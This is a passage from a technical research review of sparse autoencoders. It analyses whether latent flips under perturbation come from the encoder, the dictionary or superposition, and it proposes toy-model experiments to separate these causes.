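A flip that remains in the re-optimized code may still come from the SAE, because the solver can only combine the directions the SAE learned.

Write $v$ for a feature's true direction, $a$ for its strength, and $\hat d$ for the SAE's version of the direction, which overlaps with $v$ by $c$. The feature's contribution to the activation has two parts:

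$$a v = a c\,\hat d \;+\; a\sqrt{1-c^2}\;u ,$$

where $u$ has length one and is perpendicular to $\hat d$. The feature's latent can rebuild only the first part. The second stays in the remainder, where it counts as evidence for other latents. If the feature's latent is the only active one, another latent $j$ switches on when

$$a\sqrt{1-c^2}\;(d_j^\top u) \;>\; \lambda\,(1 - d_j^\top \hat d).$$

In the three-feature plane, a tilt of three degrees puts this crossing at a strength of 1.02, so latent 2 flipped in the Lasso code when feature 1 strengthened from 1 to 1.1. With the exact direction, the left side is zero, so latent 2 stays off at any strength.

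An error of three degrees is small for a trained SAE. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared learned directions with the true ones in synthetic data and found average overlaps between 0.33 and 0.93, depending on the type of SAE. Even at 0.93, the two directions are 22 degrees apart, and a component with 37% of the feature's strength is perpendicular to the learned direction.

### Swapping the encoder and the dictionary separately

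Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated data from known sets of 50 to 10,000 features. In the main setup, ten features are active in each example, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random matrix then maps the feature strengths to an activation with fewer dimensions, such as 47 for 100 features.

Feature 1 appears in the training data only alongside features from the first half of the list, and in the test data only alongside features from the second half, so the test puts familiar features into combinations that were absent from training. Edits to a text can also create unfamiliar combinations, especially edits optimized to attack an SAE.

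The researchers trained several types of SAE on these data and compared five ways of computing a code. They scored each by MCC, a metric O'Neill and colleagues also used, which measures the correlation between the codes and the true feature strengths.

| Method | Dictionary | How it computes the code | MCC at moderate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | The SAE's | One pass | About 0.15–0.4 |
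| Frozen decoder | The SAE's | FISTA, starting from zero | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Warm start | The SAE's | FISTA, starting from the encoder's code | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Dictionary learning | Learned without an encoder | FISTA | About 0.75–0.95 |
| Oracle | The true directions | FISTA | 0.95 or higher |

The first three methods share a dictionary, so only inference can make their results differ, and the results are nearly the same. The frozen decoder, dictionary learning and the oracle all use FISTA for inference, so the large differences between them come from the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore call the dictionary the bottleneck.

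The dictionary learning method alternates between solving for the codes and adjusting the directions to reduce reconstruction error. With 100 features, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs leveled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data, falling below 0.1. A lack of data therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' poor scores.

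The advantage of dictionary learning disappears as the number of features grows. At 10,000 features its MCC falls to about 0.3, while the oracle stays at 0.95 or higher, so the problem is still solvable but neither kind of training finds the directions. Public SAEs have 16,000 latents or more, so the larger experiments are probably the better guide to them. In those experiments, the evidence that the dictionary is at fault depends on the comparison with the oracle.

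The penalty sweep gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap between the SAE and the oracle comes from the encoder. At 5,000 features, the frozen decoder reached its best MCC, 0.4, with a penalty of about 0.5. The same SAE's encoder reached 0.25, and the oracle peaked at about 0.95. Replacing the encoder therefore closed about a fifth of the gap, and correcting the dictionary closed the rest.

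That split depends on the order of the swaps. The main comparison doesn't include a one-pass encoder trained with the true dictionary. When O'Neill and colleagues tested one, the solver clearly beat it. A bad dictionary can hide encoder errors, because a better solver helps little when the dictionary's directions are wrong. Correcting the dictionary first might therefore reveal larger encoder errors.

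Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested dictionary learning on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. Classifiers trained on its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. This shows that solving for each code is practical at that size. The comparison doesn't separate encoder error from dictionary error, because both the dictionary and the inference method changed.

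### A diagnosis at three levels

A low MCC can come from wrong directions in the dictionary or from an encoder that picks the wrong latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measure three things to tell these apart.

**Direction match** is the cosine between each learned direction and the true direction paired with it. It depends only on the SAE's weights, so the encoder can't affect it. The lengths of the learned directions were about right, and substituting the true lengths didn't change recovery, so the error is in where the directions point.

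**Support precision** is the share of active latents whose feature is present, and **support recall** is the share of present features whose latent is active.

**Overall recovery** is the MCC, which combines the effects of both parts.

If direction match is high and recovery is low, the problem is in the encoder. If direction match is low, the dictionary limits what any encoder can do. The support measures then show how the code fails. In smaller experiments, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of all latents, with a precision of about 0.1. With ten features active out of 100, switching on every latent would give the same precision. Because nearly all latents are on, any information these codes carry about the features is in the latents' values. Such an SAE could have a low flip rate because its latents rarely switch off.

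At 5,000 features, precision was 0.009 for ReLU, 0.005 for JumpReLU and 0.03 for TopK, compared with 0.002 for choosing latents at random. Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of the encoder, but they pair latents with features by comparing directions. When the directions are mostly wrong, the pairing is close to arbitrary, and even a perfect solver would appear to choose the wrong latents. Precision can therefore identify a bad encoder only when direction match is high.

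Computing the same precision for the frozen-decoder code would fix this. Any difference from the encoder's precision must come from inference, because both use the same dictionary and pairing.

### Results that point back to the encoder

The paper is inconsistent about how much the encoder matters. Barin-Pacela and colleagues wrote in the conference proceedings abstract that the amortization gap dominates all other sources of error, and that solving for each code helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the abstract of the updated version, they instead call dictionary learning the bottleneck. One appendix reports that the frozen-decoder and warm-start methods consistently improve on the encoders, mostly on withheld combinations, but another reports no consistent gain in accuracy.

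In a further appendix, SAEs score only 0.2 to 0.5 even when the activation has enough dimensions for near-perfect recovery. The solvers they are compared with use other dictionaries, so either the encoder or the dictionary could explain the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't support the appendix's claim that the encoder is the bottleneck.

TopK is the most important exception. At 100 features, its directions overlapped with the true ones by 0.93 on average. FISTA with that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on withheld combinations, before any further dictionary learning. TopK's own encoder leveled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, also with 100 features, and its support precision was 0.49. The two MCC figures come from different experiments and may not be fully comparable. If they are, replacing the encoder roughly doubled recovery, and the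 encoder was the main fault under the three-level diagnosis.

Whether this holds for large TopK SAEs is unclear, because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, the advantage disappears at 5,000 features, where learned directions overlap with the true ones by only 0.2 to 0.35. But according to the captions of two figures, TopK keeps an overlap above 0.9 and a precision of about 0.5 at every size. If the text is right, a large TopK SAE has a bad dictionary, whereas the captions imply a good dictionary with a bad encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have released their code, so rerunning it could settle this.

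A small experiment with three features in two dimensions shows a failure that does seem to come from the encoder. The training data paired feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. After a hidden layer of 256 units was added, the encoder recovered the training pairs almost perfectly. On the withheld pair, it still assigned every activation to features that had occurred together in training. Sparse coding recovered all three pairs. A more powerful encoder may therefore reduce flips on ordinary text but not on edits that create new combinations of features.

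The encoder may have caused a bad dictionary during training. Vafaii and colleagues point out that the two are coupled, because the encoder's codes determine how each update changes the dictionary's directions. If the encoder keeps activating the skiing latent on sentences about weather, training will pull the skiing direction toward weather. Replacing the encoder afterwards would not correct that direction. "Dictionary error" therefore describes where the fault is now, but the fix may still be to train with better inference.

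None of these experiments perturbed an activation, so their MCC figures can't be converted into flip rates either.

The withheld combinations would make a good flip test. A researcher could take an example with feature 1 and a familiar partner, then swap in an unfamiliar partner while keeping feature 1 at the same strength. Any flip in feature 1's latent would then be an error. Running all five methods on the same pairs would show how many of these errors a better solver fixes and how many require a better dictionary.

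### Less amortized inference in language models

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute more of the problem to the encoder. They studied latents that are never active, latents that are active too often, absorption, and splitting (several latents sharing one concept). Their semi-amortized method refines the encoder's code with a few solver steps, and their non-amortized method solves for the code from scratch. Making inference less amortized significantly reduced several of these problems.

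They also propose LocA-SAE, which keeps one-pass encoding but divides the latents into groups with separate encoders. It groups latents by how much the activations that switch each one on vary in direction. The measure for latent $j$ is $1 - \|\mu_j\|$, where $\mu_j$ is the average of those activations after scaling each to length one. It is near zero when the activations point in similar directions and near one when they point in many directions. According to Paper Notes, a site that summarizes research papers, LocA-SAE has eight groups, each with its own limit on active latents, and one shared decoder.

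The results on language models are mixed. Vafaii and colleagues, reviewing the paper, note that on Pythia-160M both less amortized methods made probes for particular concepts more selective and generally improved interventions on the model's output. Extra solver steps improved reconstruction for BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed their probe scores. Solving from scratch made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and left more latents dead in a standard SAE on Pythia. LocA-SAE had no dead latents on Gemma but scored lower than a standard SAE on the same probes.

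The figures in Paper Notes are a reason for some caution about the largest gains. For a TopK SAE on Pythia, refinement cut the normalized reconstruction error from 1.499 to 0.087 and the absorption rate from 0.225 to 0.134. Under the usual normalization, an SAE that always returned the average activation would have an error of 1. An encoder that does worse than that is barely working, perhaps because of a mismatch in how the activations were scaled. The gains from repairing it are weak evidence about the encoders of well-trained SAEs.

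In another comparison, the dictionary seems more likely than the encoder to be the limit. For a BatchTopK SAE, increasing the solver steps from 5 to 50 cut the reconstruction error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption stayed about the same, at 0.110 and 0.121. Finding a much better code for the same directions did not make the latents behave more like separate concepts.

These findings are more compatible with those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues than they seem. A solver can revive a latent that the encoder never activates, if its direction is useful, but it can't separate two features that the dictionary has merged into one direction. Absorption can come from either the encoder or the dictionary. If the "yellow shovel" direction already contains the whole "shovel" direction, the sparsest code leaves the "shovel" latent off, and re-optimization will repeat the flip. If that direction contains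 only what is specific to yellow shovels, the solver needs both latents, and a flip of "shovel" is an encoder error.

### Training several SAEs on the same activations

Nobody can measure direction match in a language model because the true directions are unknown. The best available substitute is to train several SAEs on the same activations and check which flips recur, since an accidental tilt in one dictionary is unlikely to appear in all of them.

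In the plane, a tilt away from $d_2$ made latent 2 flip in the Lasso code. If a second SAE has an equal tilt toward $d_2$, the match between latent 2 and the remainder is 0.024 before feature 1 strengthens and 0.020 afterwards. Both values are far below the penalty of 0.1, so latent 2 does not flip, which correctly suggests that the first dictionary caused the flip.

A reasonable design uses three random seeds for each of three activation rules, such as ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. All nine SAEs should have the same number of latents and the same average number active. Changing the seed tests whether a flip is specific to one training run, while changing the rule tests whether it depends on how the encoder chooses latents. For instance, a latent that switches off only because TopK allows a fixed number of active latents should stay on in a JumpReLU SAE.

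#### Matching the latents

Two latents are good candidates for a match if their decoder directions are similar and their values rise and fall together on ordinary text. Each should also be the other's best match by a clear margin. The matching has to use different texts from the flip test. Otherwise, a researcher may pair latents because they happened to flip together, which guarantees that the flips recur.

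Some similarity arises by chance. Among $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m / d}$. For 16,384 latents and the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that is about 0.09. Real directions are not spread evenly, so the chance level is higher, but a cosine of 0.8 is still strong evidence of a match.

Many latents in the first SAE will have no counterpart in the second. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show theoretically that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. An unmatched latent should count as missing data, since its flip could not recur in the second SAE. If one latent in the first SAE corresponds to two in the second, the two should be treated as a group that is on when at least one of them is on. The group flips when it is on in one case and off in the other.

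Nelson and colleagues also propose a modified TopK SAE whose results vary less between runs. Using it would leave fewer latents unmatched, but it could make recurrence less informative, because a training method can be stable either by finding the right directions or by repeating the same mistake.

#### Reading the recurrence rate

The recurrence rate needs a baseline, because latents close to their cutoffs flip often in every SAE. For each latent that flipped, the researcher can choose one that started about as close to its cutoff but did not flip, and measure how often its matches in the other SAEs flip. If flips recur 60% of the time and the baseline is 50%, closeness to the cutoff explains most of the recurrence.

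Several encoders can make the same kind of mistake as the one in Case A, so the researcher also has to re-optimize each SAE's code using its own decoder. If the flip appears across the encoders but in none of the re-optimized codes, the encoders share a weakness. If it remains in one dictionary's re-optimized code but the matching latents in the other dictionaries don't flip, that dictionary is the likely cause. If it appears in the re-optimized codes for most dictionaries, the activation itself has probably changed in a way that would show up in any similar dictionary, through either interference or a real change in content.

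This test can only support a "probably", because the SAEs are not independent. They all learn from the same activations and reconstruct them as a sparse sum of fixed directions. Changing the activation rule affects which codes an SAE can return, as Mencattini and colleagues note, but leaves those assumptions in place. For example, nine SAEs trained with the same wrong number of active latents, the cause of incorrect directions in *Sparse but Wrong*, could all learn directions that are wrong in the same way. It is therefore worth training a few with half and double that number.

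Features that aren't single directions cause a different shared error. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle. Each SAE would have to cover the circle with several latents, and a small movement along the circle could switch one off and another on. That flip might recur in every SAE even though the model's representation changed only slightly. Grouping latents that cover the same region would reveal this, because the group as a whole would stay active.

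Including a dictionary trained without an encoder would help, because one-pass encoding could not have biased its directions. Vafaii and colleagues developed a way to train one, called BeFOND, in which overlapping latents suppress one another over repeated updates. They trained it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which Gemma Scope also covers, and released the code and trained models. BeFOND works on whitened activations, which have the same variance in every direction, so a researcher would have to convert its directions back to the original space before matching them. If a flip appears in both BeFOND and the ordinary SAEs, it is less likely to come from training with a one-pass encoder, though both methods still assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

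## Toy models in which the true features are known

In a toy model, the researcher sets the features and their strengths, so they can easily work out which features are present after any change and mark each flip as right or wrong. This check isn't possible in a language model, even when many SAEs agree on a flip, because nobody knows which features the model really represents.

Researchers have attacked toy models to test whether superposition makes their outputs easier to disturb. They have also trained SAEs on synthetic activations to test whether the SAEs recover the true features. But the attack studies measure outputs instead of latents, and most of the SAE studies don't perturb the input. Combining the two methods would show directly how many latent flips come from each of the encoder, the dictionary and the model.

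### Marking a flip right or wrong

Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ before a perturbation and $a'_i$ its strength afterwards, and call the feature present if its strength exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the matching latent flips but $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are on the same side of $\tau$, the flip is false. If the strength crosses $\tau$ but the latent doesn't flip, the latent has missed a change.

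The value of $\tau$ matters because an optimized attack may give dozens of absent features tiny strengths. Counting each of them as newly present would make almost any flip seem correct. One solution is to draw the strengths of active features between 0.5 and 1, set $\tau$ to 0.25, and change no strength by more than 0.2. No feature can then cross $\tau$, so every flip is false. A separate test that switches features fully on or off shows how many changes the latents miss.

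The perturbation has to change the feature strengths. With more features than dimensions, many different changes in strength produce the same displacement of $h$, so a vector added directly to $h$ does not correspond to a unique change in strengths unless the researcher built it from known features.

### Does superposition make a network vulnerable?

Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiment on this question in 2022. Their toy network compresses the strengths into a shorter vector and then tries to restore them:

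$$h = Wa, \qquad \hat a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Perturbations were limited to a tenth of the average input's length, and the worst ones were calculated from $W$ instead of found by search. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to these perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was active from always to a tenth of the time. Networks store more features per dimension when each feature is active less often. To attack an input, they added a little noise and took one step in the direction that increased the network's error fastest, again limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features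 formed antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. The dip probably occurs because an active feature makes its opposite's reading negative, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In the one pair compared in detail, the robust network had about half as much interference on average. But the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that how the features overlap matters, as well as how much.

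Neither intervention changes only superposition. Making features rarer also reduces how many are active at once. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks more robust and so hide part of the effect. For a study of SAEs, however, it is a serious confound, because codes with fewer active latents are easier to recover.

Adversarial training changes which features the network stores. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment with 70 weak features and 30 strong ones that were 30 times as large. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, even where an ordinary network kept all 100. This is unsurprising, because by a rough calculation the attacks could be about five times a weak feature's strength, enough to overwrite it. A robust network may therefore show fewer false flips partly because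 it no longer represents the features most likely to cause them.

The effect may not have the same sign in every network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features from SAE latents. On a toy network with 20 features and 5 neurons, its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with a reference calculated from the weights. According to Shi and colleagues, this estimate can rise under adversarial training when the task is simple for the network's size.

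### Attacks that the overlaps predict

Stevinson and colleagues ran their attacks on the synthetic task mentioned earlier, where an attack must change the network's answer without changing the correct answer. The input contains several numbers for each of $C$ classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear map $E$ compresses the input $x$ into an activation $h = Ex$ with fewer than $C$ dimensions. The network scores each class $c$ by $w_c^\top h$ and picks the class with the highest score.

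Suppose the attacker wants class $t$ to beat class $s$. A perturbation $\delta$ of the input changes the difference between their scores by

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top E\,\delta = g^\top \delta, \qquad g = E^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top\delta$ is at most $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$, with equality only when $\delta$ points along $g$, so the best perturbation of a given length is proportional to $g$. In the trained networks, the inputs for class $i$ all point roughly along $w_i$, so the attack changes them in proportion to $w_i^\top(w_t - w_s)$, the difference between class $i$'s overlaps with the two competing classes.

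The three-feature plane shows why overlap helps the attacker. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the directions of three classes, with one input number each, and let the original input be $(1, 0, 0)$. The best perturbation for making class 2 beat class 1 is proportional to $(-0.4,\, 0.4,\, 0.88)$. Its largest entry belongs to class 3, which the attacker isn't trying to promote. A perturbation of length 0.39 in this direction changes the input to $(0.85,\, 0.15,\, 0.33)$. The scores are then 0.74, 0.75 and $-0.14$, so the network picks class 2 although class 1 still has by far the largest input number. If the three directions were perpendicular, the attacker could only lower the first number and raise the second. The network's answer and the correct answer would both change at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, after a perturbation of length 0.71.

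Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations given by this formula with those found by a standard gradient search. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. But the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without overlap, so the match mainly confirms that the search works. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

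The controls are better evidence. When the activation had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight with two dimensions, and from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty with five dimensions. Superposition is therefore enough to make this network vulnerable, though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that vulnerability requires it.

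They also tested whether attacks on one network transfer to another trained from a different random seed. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking classes in pairs raised transfer to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations gave the networks nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. This suggests another explanation for why Li and colleagues' attacks on SAE latents partly transfer between language models, which is that models trained on similar text may have similar interference patterns. An attack could then transfer even if it barely changed the content and exploited no weakness shared by SAEs.

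#### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the class scores in image classifiers and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effect on the other classes. For a vision transformer sorting images into ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Two other architectures showed the same trend. The correlation also rose from 0.14 to 0.79 when they removed the narrow layer and instead used stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces the number of dimensions in use.

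However, widening the layer hardly protected the classifier. Going from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity. The result also means that overlap in the last layer shapes an attack but doesn't determine whether it succeeds. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else.

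They also ran a preliminary test on SAE latents, using 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images and a CLIP vision model whose SAEs have 49,152 latents. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction left accuracy on attacked images at 1 to 2% in layers 2, 5 and 8, and 11% in layer 11. The reconstruction therefore keeps most of what makes the attack work, so at least some of the changes in the latents reflect a real change in the activation. But nobody knows this model's true features, so the test can't show which of those changes are correct.

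### SAEs on data with known features

The studies of SAEs measure recovery, meaning how well the latents match the known features on unperturbed data.

#### Good scores with the wrong directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct number active. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance in the activations. But TopK found only 43% of the directions, and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all belonging to the most common features. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

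Even a solver given all the true directions might choose the wrong latents. With 20 of 3,200 features active, O'Neill and colleagues' theorem assumes at least about $20 \ln(3{,}200/20) \approx 101$ dimensions, slightly more than the 100 available. Only a test with the true dictionary could show how often the solver chooses incorrectly.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random versions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where the true features are unknown. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or kept each decoder direction within 37 degrees of its starting point. These baselines scored almost as well as trained SAEs on how well people or models could describe the latents (0.87 against 0.90), on probing for concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). Such scores therefore can't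 rule out dictionary error. The baselines could also be useful in a flip study, because if latents with nearly random directions flip as often as trained ones, the flip rate is weak evidence about what the SAE learned.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are common and others rare, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. About 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, which is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

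They tested a better solver by training SAEs that choose latents by matching pursuit, with activation widths from 256 to 1,536 dimensions. As the width fell and the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps to rebuild the activation. The SAEs also learned their dictionaries with matching pursuit, so this doesn't show that a Lasso solver with a frozen decoder has the same problem. But it means a lower reconstruction error is no evidence that the re-optimized code contains the right features.

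#### How much a better encoder could fix

*SynthSAEBench* also suggests how accurate a one-pass encoder could be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent detects its best-matching feature using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

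A linear probe reads the activation in one pass, as a JumpReLU latent does, so one-pass reading can be nearly perfect on typical data at this level of superposition. Most of the SAEs' errors come from what they failed to learn without labels. If the same is true of a real SAE, a better-trained encoder could remove many of the flips that re-optimization removes. Perturbed inputs may be harder, because an attack is a search for the rare cases where a threshold fails.

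In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a FISTA solver and kept the trained decoder fixed. Their synthetic activations have 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. The table shows the cosine between learned and true directions, then the correlation between the codes and the true strengths for each way of computing the codes.

| SAE | Features | Direction match | Encoder's code | Re-optimized code |
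|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The solver removed about 85% of the ReLU SAE's shortfall from a perfect score when the dictionary was good, but barely helped when it was bad. This supports the earlier suspicion that a bad dictionary can hide encoder errors, and it explains why Barin-Pacela and colleagues, whose SAEs had mostly wrong directions, found so little benefit from replacing the encoder. Choi and colleagues also trained dictionaries by solving for every code, while discouraging similar directions among latents that are active together. This method recovered nearly all the directions and strengths in all 16 of their settings, so the larger problems were solvable and the SAEs failed on them because of how they were trained.

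#### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A latent can have the right direction and still never respond to its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions, then matched latents to features by the absolute value of the cosine. For 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and 17 in a poorly trained one, the matched latent was never active when the feature was present. One cause was antipodal pairs, which are two features with opposite directions. A latent for one feature in the pair also matches the other perfectly when the sign is ignored. In a flip study, that latent would look completely stable for a feature it can't detect.

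Bal also found that too little training can look like superposition. A network with 20 dimensions can represent 20 features without overlap. But when each feature was active only 1% of the time, 82% of the features still overlapped after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000.

### The crossed design

No published study seems to have combined these two lines of work. Doing so would mean perturbing known features and counting false flips in SAE latents while varying both superposition and the method of computing the code. Choi and colleagues come closest, but they compared codes for unperturbed activations. A small version of the experiment would need little computing power.

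1. **Generate the activations.** Use 1,000 features with ten active at a time, each with a strength between 0.5 and 1. Start with perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, then use random directions in 500, 250 and 100. The features and how often they occur stay the same, so only their overlap and the width of the activation change. Since $10\ln(100) \approx 46$, even 100 dimensions should usually be enough to recover the true codes.
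2. **Train the SAEs.** At each width, train several with 1,000 latents and ten active on average. Match latents to features using the signed cosine, and check that each latent is active when its feature is present.
3. **Perturb the strengths.** Change the strength of a feature that is already active, or give weak strengths to absent ones. Include both random perturbations and optimized attacks.
4. **Read every activation in three ways.** Use the SAE's encoder, a solver with the SAE's frozen decoder, and a solver with the true directions. Count false flips for the same set of features each time.

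Let $F_{\text{enc}}$, $F_{\text{dec}}$ and $F_{\text{true}}$ be the numbers of false flips for the encoder, the frozen-decoder solver and the solver with the true directions. The encoder's total splits into three parts:

$$F_{\text{enc}} = \underbrace{(F_{\text{enc}} - F_{\text{dec}})}_{\text{encoder error}} + \underbrace{(F_{\text{dec}} - F_{\text{true}})}_{\text{dictionary error}} + \;F_{\text{true}} .$$

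The first difference comes from inference alone and the second from the dictionary alone, as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' comparison. The flips that remain with the true directions come from the solver or from different combinations of directions that have similar sums. Repeating the test with several penalties shows how many of these flips depend on the solver's settings.

Three perturbations in the plane illustrate the split. Each entry shows whether latent 2 falsely switches on.

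| Perturbation | Encoder | Solver, learned directions | Solver, true directions | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 strengthens from 1 to 1.1 | Yes | No | No | Encoder error |
| The same, with the learned $d_1$ tilted by three degrees | Yes | Yes | No | Dictionary error |
| Strengths change from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(0.85, 0.15, 0.33)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Look-alike sum |

The last row shows the attack from the class example. With the true directions and a penalty of 0.1, the Lasso code is about $(0.39, 0.42, 0)$. It shows feature 2 as clearly present, although its strength is only 0.15, and misses feature 3, whose strength has risen above $\tau$. The perturbation that makes the toy network's output wrong therefore also makes the Lasso code wrong, even though the solver is given every true direction.

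#### Varying the superposition

When the directions are perpendicular, the solver with the true directions should make no false flips if its minimum flip size suits $\tau$ and the penalty. Any flips left in the other two counts then come from poor training. As the activation gets narrower, the growth of each part shows how much superposition adds to it.

A fourth measurement would make the split more reliable. The researcher can fix the decoder at the true directions and train only a one-pass encoder, as O'Neill and colleagues did in one of their synthetic tests. The difference between this encoder's result and that of the solver using the true directions measures encoder error without any dictionary error. If this difference is much larger than $F_{\text{enc}} - F_{\text{dec}}$, the learned dictionary was masking encoder errors, as in Choi and colleagues' larger settings.

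As before, the researcher should search for optimized attacks against each reading separately, then test every attack on all the readings. The researcher can also attack the toy network's output, as Gorton and Lewis did, and count how many latents flip as a side effect. This would show whether perturbations that exploit the network's interference also destabilize its SAE, a question that existing studies leave open.

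#### Planting known faults

The experiment should include cases with a known answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses two that would work well here. One is a perfect SAE that has the true directions and returns the true strengths, so it should make no false flips. The other is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled. If latents are matched by direction, the shuffle creates a fault only in the encoder, because the solver finds the same directions under new indices while the encoder activates the wrong ones. Similarly, rotating each true direction by a fixed angle creates a fault only in the dictionary.

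*Sparse but Wrong* suggests a more natural dictionary fault, caused by training the SAE with the wrong number of active latents. In its toy model with 50 correlated features in 40 dimensions, the learned directions overlapped least when the SAE had roughly the correct number. Training SAEs with half and double the correct number should therefore increase dictionary error, and the crossed design should detect the increase.

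Planted faults can also test the diagnostic methods used on language models. A researcher could diagnose each flip using only the encoder, the frozen decoder and a second SAE, then check the diagnosis against the true cause. This would give an error rate for the diagnosis, which can't be measured on a language model because the true cause is unknown. For instance, the researcher could measure how often a flip that survives re-optimization and recurs in a second SAE is still a dictionary error.

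### What does not carry over

The percentages from a toy model shouldn't be applied to a language model, partly because features in small toys overlap too much. By the lower bound given earlier, 100 features in 20 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.20, compared with 0.035 for *SynthSAEBench* and 0.015 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Look-alike sums are therefore probably much more common in the small toys.

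The simplest toy models also have independent features. Real features are correlated, which affects both the model and the SAE. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations determine how a network arranges its directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations made SAE latents slightly worse detectors. Correlations also make some perturbations unrealistic. For example, it is easy to switch off "animal" while leaving "dog" on in a toy model, but that combination would rarely occur in ordinary text.

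In the crossed design, the SAE has one latent per feature, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, and a public SAE probably has far too few latents. A feature without a latent leaves its whole contribution in the remainder, where it can activate other latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, at least 12,288 features can't have a latent of their own, so it would be a good second setting for the experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate hundreds of thousands of activations per second on one GPU and train an SAE in 15 to 20 minutes.

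All of these models assume that an activation is exactly a sum of fixed directions. A property that lies on a circle, like the days of the week in the earlier example, has no true dictionary, so $F_{\text{true}}$ has no counterpart, and a flip between neighboring latents is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

Finally, these models compute nothing before the activation, so the crossed design measures look-alike sums but not stray writes. Adding a second stage would help measure stray writes. The toy network already produces restored strengths $\hat a$, which a second matrix can compress into a new activation $h_2 = W_2\hat a$. If a feature is absent from $a$ but present in $\hat a$, the first stage has made a stray write, and a correct reading of $h_2$ should include that feature. Stacking more stages would show whether such errors accumulate.

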